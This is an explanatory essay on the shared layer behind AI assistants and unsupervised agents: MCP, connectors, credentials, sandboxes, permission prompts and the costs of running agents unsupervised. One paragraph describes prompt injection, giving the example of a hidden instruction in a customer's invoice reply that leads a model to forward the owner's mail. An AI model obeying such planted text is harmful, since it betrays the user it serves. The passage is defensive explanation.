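# Shared infrastructure for AI assistants and the cost of deploying unsupervised agents

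## Assistants, agents and the parts they share

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can write a letter to a customer but cannot send it by itself. Software companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have therefore built programs that turn some of their models' output into actions, such as opening a file or refunding a payment.

Some of the resulting products are assistants, which are AI systems supervised by a person who starts each task and approves or watches the actions. Others are unsupervised agents, which carry out many actions towards a goal without anyone approving or watching each one. Both need a way to reach outside services, permission to use them, and limits on what they can access. They mostly get these from the same protocols, connectors, credentials, sandboxes and permission systems, which together form the shared layer. A company that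 pays for this layer in order to sell assistants is also paying for some of what an unsupervised agent needs, though how much is an open question.

### How a model comes to act

To let a model use a tool, a developer writes a short description that gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the inputs it takes. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail, for instance, lists a tool named create_draft, which takes recipient addresses, a subject and a body, and returns only an identifier for the new draft. The model receives the description along with the user's request. It can then make a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in the inputs. An ordinary program has to read this text and run the tool.

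Anthropic's *How tool use works* breaks the cycle into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and a signal that it has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The application runs each call and formats the output.
4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results.
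5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops for some other reason, usually because it has produced a final answer.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Between steps 2 and 3, a proposed action exists only as text. A developer can have the application run the call at once, check it against a list of rules, or show it to a person and wait. Developers don't always have this choice, because Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where the cycle can repeat several times before the application gets anything back.

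OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes a loop that ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call, and notes that a model could make hundreds of calls before writing that message. Outside developers can also use an existing loop. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, agents they build with the company's software kit run the same loop as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

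### The invoice example

Small businesses already use AI assistants to find unpaid invoices and email the customers. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a package for small businesses that includes an invoice chaser, and Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* describes a similar workflow for overdue bills. The model reads each overdue invoice, scores the customer on past payments, and drafts a reminder that is friendly for customers who usually pay on time and firmer for those who repeatedly pay late. The owner reads the drafts, makes any changes she wants, and approves them before anything is sent.

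Suppose this owner bills through Stripe, a payments company. When she types her request, the application already has access to Stripe's tools because Stripe runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. AI applications use it to find and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through this standard, and a connector is a ready-made link between an AI application and one outside service. The model proposes a call to list the invoices.

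Stripe requires proof of who authorized a request, so the application needs a credential. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends OAuth, a common procedure in which the account owner signs in and chooses what to allow, and Stripe then gives the application a token of limited scope. The owner has then given the application delegated access, which is permission to use a service on her behalf.

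The list comes back and the model picks out the overdue invoice. It may write a few lines of code to count the days, and that code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code can reach. Then the model drafts the email and proposes a call to send it. The application holds the call and displays a permission prompt, a request that the owner approve or refuse this one action. She approves, and the application sends the email.

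The same invoice job could run every night at two o'clock. This would be a headless run, which is started by a script, schedule or event and has no interface for asking anyone questions. Claude Code has offered such runs since April 2026, first as routines and later as scheduled tasks. They are meant mainly for software work but would suit the invoice job well enough. The user saves a prompt, a schedule and a set of connectors, and the job runs on Anthropic's computers while the user's laptop is shut.

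A scheduled task uses the same protocol and connectors as the daytime run. Anthropic includes all of a user's connectors by default, and the model can use them to write as well as read. Its messages and other actions appear under the user's name.

The credential may carry over too, but only temporarily. Stripe ends an OAuth session 14 days after the first authorisation, even if the application keeps renewing its token, so a nightly job that relied on one would then lose access to the invoices unless the owner signed in again. For software that needs "independent, persistent access", Stripe offers a separate kind of key, which the owner creates with only the permissions the job needs.

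The sandbox makes little difference. By default, a scheduled task can reach only an approved list of internet addresses, mostly sites where programmers download software, but connectors are exempt because their traffic passes through Anthropic's servers. Similarly, Codex's sandbox covers the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, but Bolin explains that tools from MCP servers have to supply their own safeguards. In both products, the email to the customer would travel outside the sandbox, whether or not anyone was supervising.

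The remaining part, the permission check, differs between the two runs. In the unsupervised run, nobody is there to read the draft. In July 2026 Anthropic described its routines as having "no approval prompts during a run". It has since reworded this, and a run can now stop to wait for the user in some circumstances. Anthropic also specifies that the saved prompt cannot count as consent to anything that comes up during the run, since it shows only that an authorised session on the account stored it beforehand. Stripe has its own check. Listing invoices needs no confirmation, but if an agent makes a refund on a user's behalf, the user has to approve it on Stripe's website within 24 hours and then tell the agent to try again. An agent working overnight under the owner's sign-in could therefore read invoices without stopping, but would have to wait until morning to issue a refund.

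Even in the nightly version, the owner has to read the record of a run to find out whether the right customers got the right reminders. This is because Anthropic marks a run as succeeded when the session ends without a reported failure, whether or not the model did what the prompt asked.

### Autonomy and action space

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its action space. Autonomy is the agent's ability to carry out tasks without outside direction, which depends on how the system is configured. The action space is the set of things the agent can do in the world, which depends on its tools. Stein sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model.

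The choice of tools limits the harm an unsupervised agent can do. Google's MCP server for Gmail lists nine tools, which can search, read and label mail and prepare drafts, but cannot send anything. Workato's competing server has a tool for sending mail, send_draft, according to the company's *Gmail MCP server*. If the nightly invoice agent had only Google's server, it could run without permission prompts, and the worst it could do to a customer relationship would be to leave an embarrassing draft for the owner to find. The same model on the same schedule could email every customer if it used Workato's server.

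An agent's tools also limit the damage from outside interference. Prompt injection is text, planted in a page, file or tool result, that a model treats as an instruction. A customer's reply to an invoice might contain a hidden instruction to forward the owner's other correspondence, and the model might obey it as though the owner had typed it. Stein points out that an agent can carry out such an instruction only if it has the tools to do so.

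Autonomy can also vary while the tools stay fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. It describes one agent in several settings, with the same model, tools, computer and request (to explain the economic effect of generative AI in the United States). When the user is an "operator", the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. A "collaborator" edits the agent's plan and keeps some of the tasks. A "consultant" comments on work that the agent plans and carries out, and can pause that work but not take it over. In the last two settings, the user is an "approver" and then an "observer", who does little more than watch.

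Sources differ somewhat on whether autonomy can be chosen independently of a model's capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an older scheme in which autonomy increases as AI becomes more capable. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil take a middle position, in which capability sets a maximum level of autonomy and the organisation decides how far below it to stay. They compare this to employment, where someone able to do a job alone may still need a signature first. Feng and colleagues go further and allow that a fairly weak agent can run alone if the task is simple and well defined.

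The disagreement matters less for the invoice job than it might seem. The permission prompt is a setting, and any model will run with it switched off. With a better model, the owner will regret switching it off less often, so capability still affects the cost of the job through the errors that nobody catches.

Most people do not yet let agents run entirely unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* classifies most current agents as less than fully autonomous, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at or below the level where a person supervises or can reverse what the agent does. But the products make it easy to stop supervising. Anthropic tells small-business owners that they can approve the plan first or, when they are ready, let a workflow run "end-to-end", although its tutorial still has them approve every message. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is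 now the default in Claude Code*, automated approval became the default on several of its plans, so a software check approves or rejects proposed actions in place of a person.

### What an agent costs

Six kinds of cost recur whenever someone puts an agent to work.

| Cost item | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Building and maintaining the link to an outside service | Mostly once per service, however many agents use it |
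| Access | Creating, limiting, renewing and revoking credentials | For each agent, with renewals |
| Containment | Designing a sandbox and running code inside it | Design once, machine time on every run |
| Model computing | Running the model on its input at each step | Every run |
| Supervision | A person's time approving actions, watching them or checking afterwards | Every run, sometimes every action |
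| Expected loss | The chance of harm multiplied by its size | Every run |

Connecting models to outside services is the clearest example of work that one party can do for many. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* that without a common standard, each model company has its own format for tool calls, each service has its own interface, and developers have to bridge the differences themselves. Even with a standard, somebody has to run the servers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), developers who wanted scheduled runs before routines were available had to manage the timers, infrastructure and tooling such as MCP servers on their own.

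Model computing is different, because each request in the loop resends everything that came before. Suppose a job starts with 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and every tool call adds 1,000. Ten requests then use 95,000 input tokens and twenty use 290,000, so doubling the number of requests roughly triples the cost of input. Companies reduce this cost by storing and reusing the computation for input that has not changed. Bolin reports that when this works, the cost of running the model rises in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square.

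Supervising an agent is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the supervisor's time. In an invented example, reading a reminder takes the owner 30 seconds, worth 25 cents of her time. One reminder in a thousand would go to the wrong customer, and she would always catch it. If a misdirected reminder costs her $200 to put right, the expected loss from not checking is 20 cents per reminder, and she does slightly better to let the agent run alone. If it costs $2,000, the expected loss is $2 and she should keep reading. The same model can therefore sensibly run alone on one job and not on another. Zheng and colleagues make a similar contrast between an agent that commits changes to a source code repository, where a programmer can undo them, and one that issues commands to a chemical process.

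It helps to put the six items into one line. Let K be what it costs to build the connections and design the sandbox, shared among N agents, and A the cost of setting up and keeping up one agent's access. On each run, let c be the machine time for the sandbox, m the model computing, s the supervision, p the chance of harm and L its size. One agent over n runs then costs

K/N + A + n(c + m + s + pL).

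If companies building assistants have already paid for K, a newcomer deploying an unsupervised agent may pay almost none of it. That is a large saving for someone trying out an agent for a week. For an agent that runs every night for years, the items inside the brackets make up nearly the whole cost, and a free connector doesn't reduce them unless the work on assistants has also made sandboxes and models cheaper to run, checks quicker or accidents rarer. The question is which of these costs are lower because companies built assistants first, and by how much.

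## Tool calling and the Model Context Protocol

Companies have gone further to share the cost of connection than any of the other five, mainly through MCP. Anthropic designed MCP for assistants, but unsupervised agents can use it just as well.

### From adapters to a common standard

The first developers who wanted a model to look up an order or read a calendar had to write their own adapter, a program that translates between one AI application and one service. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let an outside company describe its service in a file for ChatGPT to read. In June it added function calling, which lets a developer describe a function to the model; to call the function, the model returns its name and inputs as structured text. This gave developers a consistent way to get a tool call from a model, but they still had to write the program that carried it out, and other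 model companies used different formats.

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation" and presents MCP as a standard way to connect assistants to the systems that hold a company's data, so that models give better answers. David Soria Parra, who created MCP with a colleague at Anthropic, recalled in a September 2026 talk that models at the time of the release could not work for long without human involvement, and that developers could build little more than demonstrations with the protocol. According to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on the talk, he dated the first real agent use to 2025, when coding agents spread. Compilers and automated tests could check these agents' work and help them correct mistakes.

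OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025. In December of that year, Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that by then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol, which had more than 10,000 active public servers.

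The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, but the Model Context Protocol Blog said at the time of the transfer that MCP's maintainers would keep control of its technical direction. Anyone can propose a change. Anthropic still has a good deal of influence, since both lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work there, as the French article *Le protocole MCP (Model Context Protocol), norme open source régissant les interactions* points out.

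### How one call works

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients, and servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) defines a host as an AI application that connects to MCP servers, and a client as the component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. The small-business owner's invoice application is therefore a host, with one client for the billing service's server and another for the email service's. A server can run on the user's machine or a remote one. It exchanges messages with the client in JSON-RPC, an existing general-purpose format for calling a named procedure in another program.

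The client begins by asking the server for its list of tools. Each tool's description includes a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. An invented billing service might return this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "List invoices with a given status",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "status": { "type": "string" } }
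  }
}
```

The model uses the names and descriptions to decide which tool to call, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) explains, so a vague description can lead it to the wrong one. When the model proposes a call, the client sends the server a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_invoices",
    "arguments": { "status": "overdue" },
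    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "invoice-chaser", "version": "2.1" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the invoices and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Invoice 112, Hartley Ltd, $840, 19 days overdue" }
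    ]
  }
}
```

The client uses the number 7 to match the reply to its request, and the host's loop continues as before.

An MCP request does not show whether the owner typed it or a timer triggered it. The closest indication is the capabilities field, where an application can declare that it can pass a server's questions to a user. MCP also does not specify how a person should approve a call before it runs, so whoever builds the host decides. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* gives the example of NextChat, an open-source chat program whose code runs tool calls without asking for approval. Unsupervised agents can therefore also use a server that a billing company wrote for assistants, even if the company did not intend this.

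### The revision of July 2026

These messages follow the version of MCP that the maintainers released on 28 July 2026, the protocol's largest revision since launch. They revised it mainly to make servers easier to run at large scale. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* says that the original design suited one client talking to one server on the same machine, but that the company "hit a hard wall" when it tried to run MCP servers across its cloud.

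Sessions caused the trouble. Under the previous version, the client and server began with a handshake to settle the protocol version and the features they supported. The server then issued a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. Suppose a billing company ran ten copies of its server. The copy that issued the ID held the session in memory, so the company had to route all of that client's requests to that copy or maintain a shared store that all ten could read. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) notes that both options added cost and made capacity harder to change.

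The new version has no handshake and no sessions. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's details, as in the example above, so any of the ten copies can answer it. The company can use ordinary website equipment to send requests to each copy in turn, start more copies when traffic rises and shut them down when it falls. Each request also names its method and tool in a header, a label outside the main message, so a gateway can direct or limit traffic by reading only the header. Clients can also save a server's tool list for as long as the server allows. Previously, they fetched the list again or kept a connection open to learn of changes.

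Some services still need to keep information between calls. In the Model Context Protocol Blog's example of a shopping basket, the server returns a basket number, and the model includes it as an ordinary input when it adds an item. The maintainers have found that this often works better than a hidden session, because the number is visible to the model, which can use it with other tools. One drawback, according to ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, is that an application now has to manage this information itself. If it keeps intermediate results in the conversation instead of a database, the model has more text to process at every step.

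A change to how servers request input matters more to an agent working alone. For example, Supabase, a database company, wants users to confirm any query that would delete data. Previously, a server had to hold a connection open while it waited for the answer. According to the maintainers' announcement on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), it now sends its question in a reply marked "input_required", and the client later repeats the original call with the answer attached. Because the repeated call contains everything the server needs, the answer could in principle arrive hours later, when the owner wakes up. The call still does not go through until someone or something answers.

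The revision also made it easier to add and remove features. Extensions are optional additions with their own version numbers, and the developer of a simple server can ignore them. One extension, Tasks, handles jobs that outlast a single request. The maintainers must now give at least twelve months' notice before dropping a feature.

These changes make each call cheaper for the company running the server, although the announcement gives no figure for the saving. Agent owners benefit only indirectly, if services offer more capacity or lower prices. The revision also created work in the short run. PPC Land's *mcp forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on advertising companies that had built on the old design. The maintainers expect that developers who have moved to the July version can adopt later versions without rewriting the same parts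 again.

The core specification has not changed since. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The extensions have changed faster. *Skills Over MCP Is Now Officially Beta* (Lane, 2026) reported that an extension for skills, which are folders of written instructions for doing a particular job with a server's tools, entered public testing on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced support for it on 24 November, with Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian among the first suppliers.

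Skills move some of the user's work to the service. A billing company could supply the procedure for chasing a late payer, which the owner would otherwise have to write into the saved prompt for her nightly run. The company would also gain some influence over how the model used its service, as Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* observes. As one safeguard, each skill comes with a list of checksums, short codes computed from the contents of its files. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* that approval applies to exactly the files on that list.

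### The adapter arithmetic

Suppose five AI applications need to reach the same 40 services. Without a common standard, they need 5 × 40 = 200 adapters. With MCP, each application needs a client and each service needs a server, which makes 45 programs. Adding a sixth application takes 40 more adapters without the standard, but only one more client with MCP. If that application is an unsupervised agent, its developer can use the 40 servers that the service providers built for other people's assistants.

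The amount of work MCP saves depends on the number of applications. With one application it saves nothing, since 40 adapters become 41 clients and servers. With two, 80 adapters become 42 clients and servers. With five, 200 adapters become 45, so MCP would still take less work if each client or server took four times as much work as an adapter, because the total would equal the work of 180 adapters. The benefit therefore goes mostly to applications added later, which include most unsupervised agents. Some agents don't need a new client. For example, Claude Code uses its existing client when it runs the invoice job on a schedule.

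ITmedia's article on the revision gives the same calculation in general form, with n × m adapters reduced to n + m programs, and calls it idealised. One reason is that 200 hand-written adapters may be the wrong comparison. Most services already had an API, an interface for other programs, and *DADL* (2026) describes most MCP servers as mechanical translations of the API's documentation. It cites AutoMCP, by Mastouri and colleagues, which generates servers from such documentation. AutoMCP succeeded 76% of the time at first and 94.2% after automated repairs. If software can write an adapter in minutes, an agent's developer could have managed without the assistants' connections at a modest cost, and MCP has saved less than the number of programs suggests.

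Some agents can also do without MCP servers. A coding agent can type commands into a shell, a text interface for operating a computer, and many services offer a command-line program. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports Steinberger's argument that models handle these programs better than MCP tools because their training data contains decades of shell manuals and tutorials but relatively little about tool schemas. On this view, a new program is "just another Unix command", and the model can learn it by reading the built-in help. Agents would then rely on an older shared layer that programmers built for one another long before AI assistants existed.

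The arithmetic also treats all servers and clients as interchangeable. A server can send the same result in more than one form, and its developer cannot know which form a given client will show the model. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026) lists this as a problem to fix. Error rates also differ between clients. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* covers calls to the server run by PostHog, a product analytics company. In early October 2026, the error rate for the ten busiest clients ranged from 1.7% to 5.0%. About 64% of the failures were internal errors and 29% were validation errors, which usually mean the inputs did not fit the schema.

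These rates compound over a long run. If each call has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, a run of 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one failure. At 1.7%, the chance is 29%. The model receives the error and can often try again, so most failures probably lead to only a few extra requests. But nobody is there to step in during a nightly run if the retry also fails.

The costs of access and upkeep also remain. A free client doesn't include permission to use anyone's account, and the maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that MCP's authorisation still assumes a person will approve access in a browser. In the earlier formula, the standard lowers K/N, the agent's share of the cost of building connections. It leaves A, the cost of access, largely unchanged, and can raise m, the amount of model computation on each run.

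### What tool descriptions cost

The increase in m comes from the tool list, which the host resends with every request. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gathers measurements from three public audits. The last column below multiplies these measurements by ten to match the earlier example of a ten-request job.

| Server | Tools | Tokens per request | Tokens over ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
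| Web search | 5–8 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 10–15 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Git (version control) | 15–20 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Company database | 106 | 54,600 | 546,000 |
| GitHub (code hosting), all tools | 93 | 55,000 | 550,000 |

The job in that example used 95,000 input tokens. Slack's tools would raise the total by about a fifth, while GitHub's would raise it to 645,000, nearly seven times the original.

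Sending the same tool descriptions again costs less when the model company reuses stored computation. If the company charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has already processed, sending GitHub's descriptions in ten requests costs as much as 104,500 new tokens, instead of 550,000. The descriptions have to arrive in the same order every time for this to work, so Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the official list of changes in the July revision, recommends that servers keep their tools in a fixed order.

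Stored descriptions still take up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. GitHub's tools fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window, or 5.5% of a million-token window. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) considers this a bigger problem than the price, since a model with many servers can run out of room before it finishes its job. The maintainers write in their roadmap that models also tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* cites studies in which models began to invent inputs, or mix up those of different tools, once the window was about 70% full.

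MCP does not require a host to show the model every tool description, and several hosts no longer do. Anthropic offers a tool search that lets the model look up a description when it needs one. In the company's own tests, this cut token use by 85%, to 8,700, and raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%, according to adilghazali's *anthropic measured the token problem*. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists of tools. Google has since brought the same idea to Gemini, and MCP's maintainers plan to build something similar into the protocol, so that a server can start with a few tools and reveal others as the conversation narrows.

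*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) estimates that loading tool descriptions in stages saves more than 90% of their tokens but takes two to three times as many tool calls. Each extra request resends the conversation so far, which can cancel out the saving. Suppose that in the ten-request job with GitHub's tools, loading in stages cuts the descriptions by 90% and each new call again adds 1,000 tokens. The total falls from 645,000 tokens to 400,000 if the number of requests doubles, but rises to 750,000 if it triples. For a small server like Slack's, loading in stages uses more tokens in both cases.

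In a different remedy, which Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that makes several calls and returns only the results the model needs. Anthropic uses it in Claude for Excel, where a spreadsheet can have thousands of rows.

General claims about MCP's overhead are unreliable because so much depends on the host. One widely quoted figure is 35 times the overhead of command-line tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* traces this figure to a comparison that wasn't peer-reviewed, whose authors attribute the gap to large tool lists and many calls. For the invoice job, removing every connector except those for invoices and email may be enough.

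### How much people use MCP

Most published figures count downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. In December 2025, Anthropic reported more than 97 million a month for the Python and TypeScript versions. On 28 July 2026, the maintainers reported close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million. By late November, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counted more than 700 million in 30 days.

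These totals cover different sets of programming languages, so they are not directly comparable. Soria Parra and Delimarsky give a consistent series for five languages, which rises from just over 90 million a month in November 2025 to over 700 million a month one year later, a nearly eightfold increase.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, however. Automated systems that build and test software may download the same library many times a day, whereas an office worker who switches on a connector in ChatGPT downloads nothing. Counts of tool calls are a better measure. According to ITmedia's report on Soria Parra's talk, Claude made more than 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connectors in the first quarter of 2026, but there is no published data to check this figure against. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that ChatGPT's monthly calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January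 level. It gives no absolute number, and growth of that size is easier from a small base.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, says its server has over a million users a month and handles more than five million calls every working day. At 21 working days a month, that is roughly 100 calls per user a month. A person who asks an assistant a few questions a day could easily produce that many, because one question often leads to several calls, and so could a single agent working through a backlog overnight.

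None of these counts separates supervised calls from unsupervised ones. PostHog's comes closest because it breaks down calls by the program that made them. In early October 2026, Anthropic's kit for building agents made 2.6% of the calls to PostHog's server, custom code made 3.5%, and Claude's desktop application made 4.0%. Claude Code made the largest share, 32%, but it can run either with a programmer at the keyboard or unattended on a schedule.

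## Connectors and the actions they open to agents

A developer who gives an agent someone else's connector inherits that person's design decisions. Whoever wrote the connector chose which of the service's functions a model can use, how to describe them, and what the model receives when a call fails. If they expected a user to approve each call, they had little reason to guard against mistakes the user would catch.

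### How a developer makes a connector

An online service's existing API is usually a REST API, a set of operations that each apply a method to an address. By convention, GET reads data, POST creates something or triggers an action, PUT and PATCH change what exists, and DELETE removes it. Many companies publish an OpenAPI specification, a file that lists every operation and its inputs in a standard format.

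The developer begins by choosing operations, because models cope badly with hundreds of tools. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, counted 1,114 operations in GitHub's specification but only 51 tools in its official MCP server. For each operation she keeps, the developer writes a short function. An invented one for a billing service might look like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
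def list_invoices(status: str):
    """List invoices with a given status, such as 'overdue'."""
    reply = requests.get(BILLING_API + "/invoices",
                         params={"status": status},
                         headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + TOKEN})
    return reply.json()
```

MCP's software kit uses the sentence in triple quotation marks as the description the model reads, and builds the schema from "status: str". The remaining lines send a request to the billing service and return the reply.

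A tool's description usually needs more care than its code, because the model uses the description to choose between tools. Mastouri and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that examined 856 tools and found at least one flaw in 97.1% of their descriptions. In 56% of cases, the description did not clearly state what the tool was for.

Error messages also need rewriting. The function above passes on whatever the billing service returns, which might be an error code and a line of text for programmers. A more careful developer would have it return "The service is busy; wait 30 seconds and try again" or "There is no customer with this number", so that the model can retry only when a second attempt is worthwhile.

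### How much new work a connector holds

Mastouri and colleagues narrowed the official MCP catalogue of July 2025 to 116 servers and could list the tools of 114. Of these, 101 (88.6%) had tools that called the company's REST API. Every tool did so in 87 servers, and only some did in the other 14. The remaining 13 servers worked in other ways, such as connecting directly to a database.

The researchers' selection makes this share higher than it would be for all official servers. Of the 279 working repositories in the catalogue, they kept only the 165 whose companies publicly document a REST API, then dropped those with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

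They also found that in 80 of the 87 fully REST-backed servers (92%), every tool was a bare wrapper, like the invented function above. Each tool converted the model's inputs into a request, sent it, and returned the answer, with only routine handling of sign-in, formatting and errors. The other seven servers did more. For example, the server from Bright Data, which sells web data, has a tool that fetches a page and then uses a model to extract structured information from it.

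A connector therefore contains little new engineering. The expensive parts are the billing system, its API and the documentation, which the company has usually already paid for to serve ordinary software customers. To connect its service to assistants, the company mainly has to choose which operations to offer, describe them, and run the server. Reusing the connector saves an agent's developer only this added work. The rest of the developer's savings come from decades of earlier spending on web software.

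Most of these servers also did not require a person to sign in at the time of use. Forty-two of the 87 took an API key (a fixed password for programs), 15 took a similar token, and only nine used OAuth.

### What developers leave out

Mastouri and colleagues could compare the tools of 42 servers with the companies' OpenAPI specifications. The median server exposed 19% of the available operations. The median was 68% for APIs with 25 or fewer operations and 6% for those with more than 300. These percentages are approximate because a language model did most of the matching between tools and operations. On a sample that the researchers had matched by hand, the model found exactly the right operations for 78% of tools.

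The omissions follow a pattern. The table shows how many operations of each kind reached a model, calculated from the researchers' totals and coverage rates.

| Kind of operation | In the 42 APIs | Exposed through tools | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (GET) | 3,418 | 663 | 19% |
| Create, change or trigger (POST, PUT, PATCH) | 2,679 | 293 | 11% |
| Delete (DELETE) | 867 | 57 | 7% |

On average, servers also left out around nine in ten of the operations that manage users, permissions, sign-in and settings. Mastouri and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice by the developers. They inferred this from the code without interviewing the developers, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

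This curation gives an unsupervised agent some protection, though less than one might infer from the low figure for deletion. Many services keep deleted items in a bin for a month, but sending an email or making a payment, normally a POST operation, is not easy to reverse.

Of the 968 tools that the researchers matched, 99 combine several operations. For example, the security company GitGuardian has a tool called manage_incident that can assign, resolve, ignore or reopen a security incident, depending on its inputs. An owner who wants a nightly agent to assign incidents but never mark one as ignored cannot arrange this by allowing or blocking the tool by name, so something has to inspect the inputs of each call.

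An agent's owner can also get around a missing tool by installing a different server. Google's Gmail server has no tool for sending mail, but in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 18 such tools on other people's servers. They collected server listings from 17 marketplaces, reduced these to 124,267 distinct projects, and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code. After sorting the tools by function, they found that 98.5% had at least one alternative and 74.1% had at least 20. In a manual check, 85% of the pairs their method grouped together were comparable.

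The alternatives vary widely in quality. The projects behind the 18 Gmail tools had between 0 and 1,015 stars and had last been updated between 15 and 480 days earlier. In 60% of the functions that Tang and colleagues examined for upkeep, some of the candidate projects were maintained and others were abandoned. If a company leaves a dangerous action out of its own server, an owner who wants that action may get it from a stranger instead.

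### From reading to acting

Stein measured how the mix of public tools changed between November 2024 and February 2026. He searched GitHub and Smithery, a public registry from which people install MCP servers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were not real servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The same model then labelled each tool as one that reads, analyses or acts, and matched it to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time for reading, analysing or acting, and 78% of the time for the broad field of work.

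Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of the tools and about 5% of downloads. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, although the Python registry that supplied this data has mostly Western users.

Tang and colleagues put 85% of tools outside software development, which seems to contradict Stein. The difference is probably due in part to how they define their categories. Stein's category covers designing and maintaining all kinds of IT systems, and he found that search and security tools made up much of it, whereas Tang and colleagues sorted tools by the operation they perform. Their collection is also more than seven times larger than his and includes servers with no stars, which Stein excluded. Both results could hold if the supply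 of tools is large and varied but people mostly download those for programming.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. But action tools made up 36% of all published tools, so the shift comes more from what people install than from what developers write.

Much of the increase comes from general-purpose tools, which work in an open environment, such as the whole web or a user's desktop, rather than with one service. Examples include Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser, and Desktop Commander, which can run any command on the user's machine. The general-purpose share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act. These tools weaken the protection gained by limiting a connector to a carefully chosen list of operations.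 A billing connector may leave out refunds, but an agent with a browser and the owner's login can still issue them on the billing company's website.

Stein's download figures count installations, not tool calls, and exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They also leave out hosted connectors, such as those a user switches on in Claude or ChatGPT, and companies' private servers. Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

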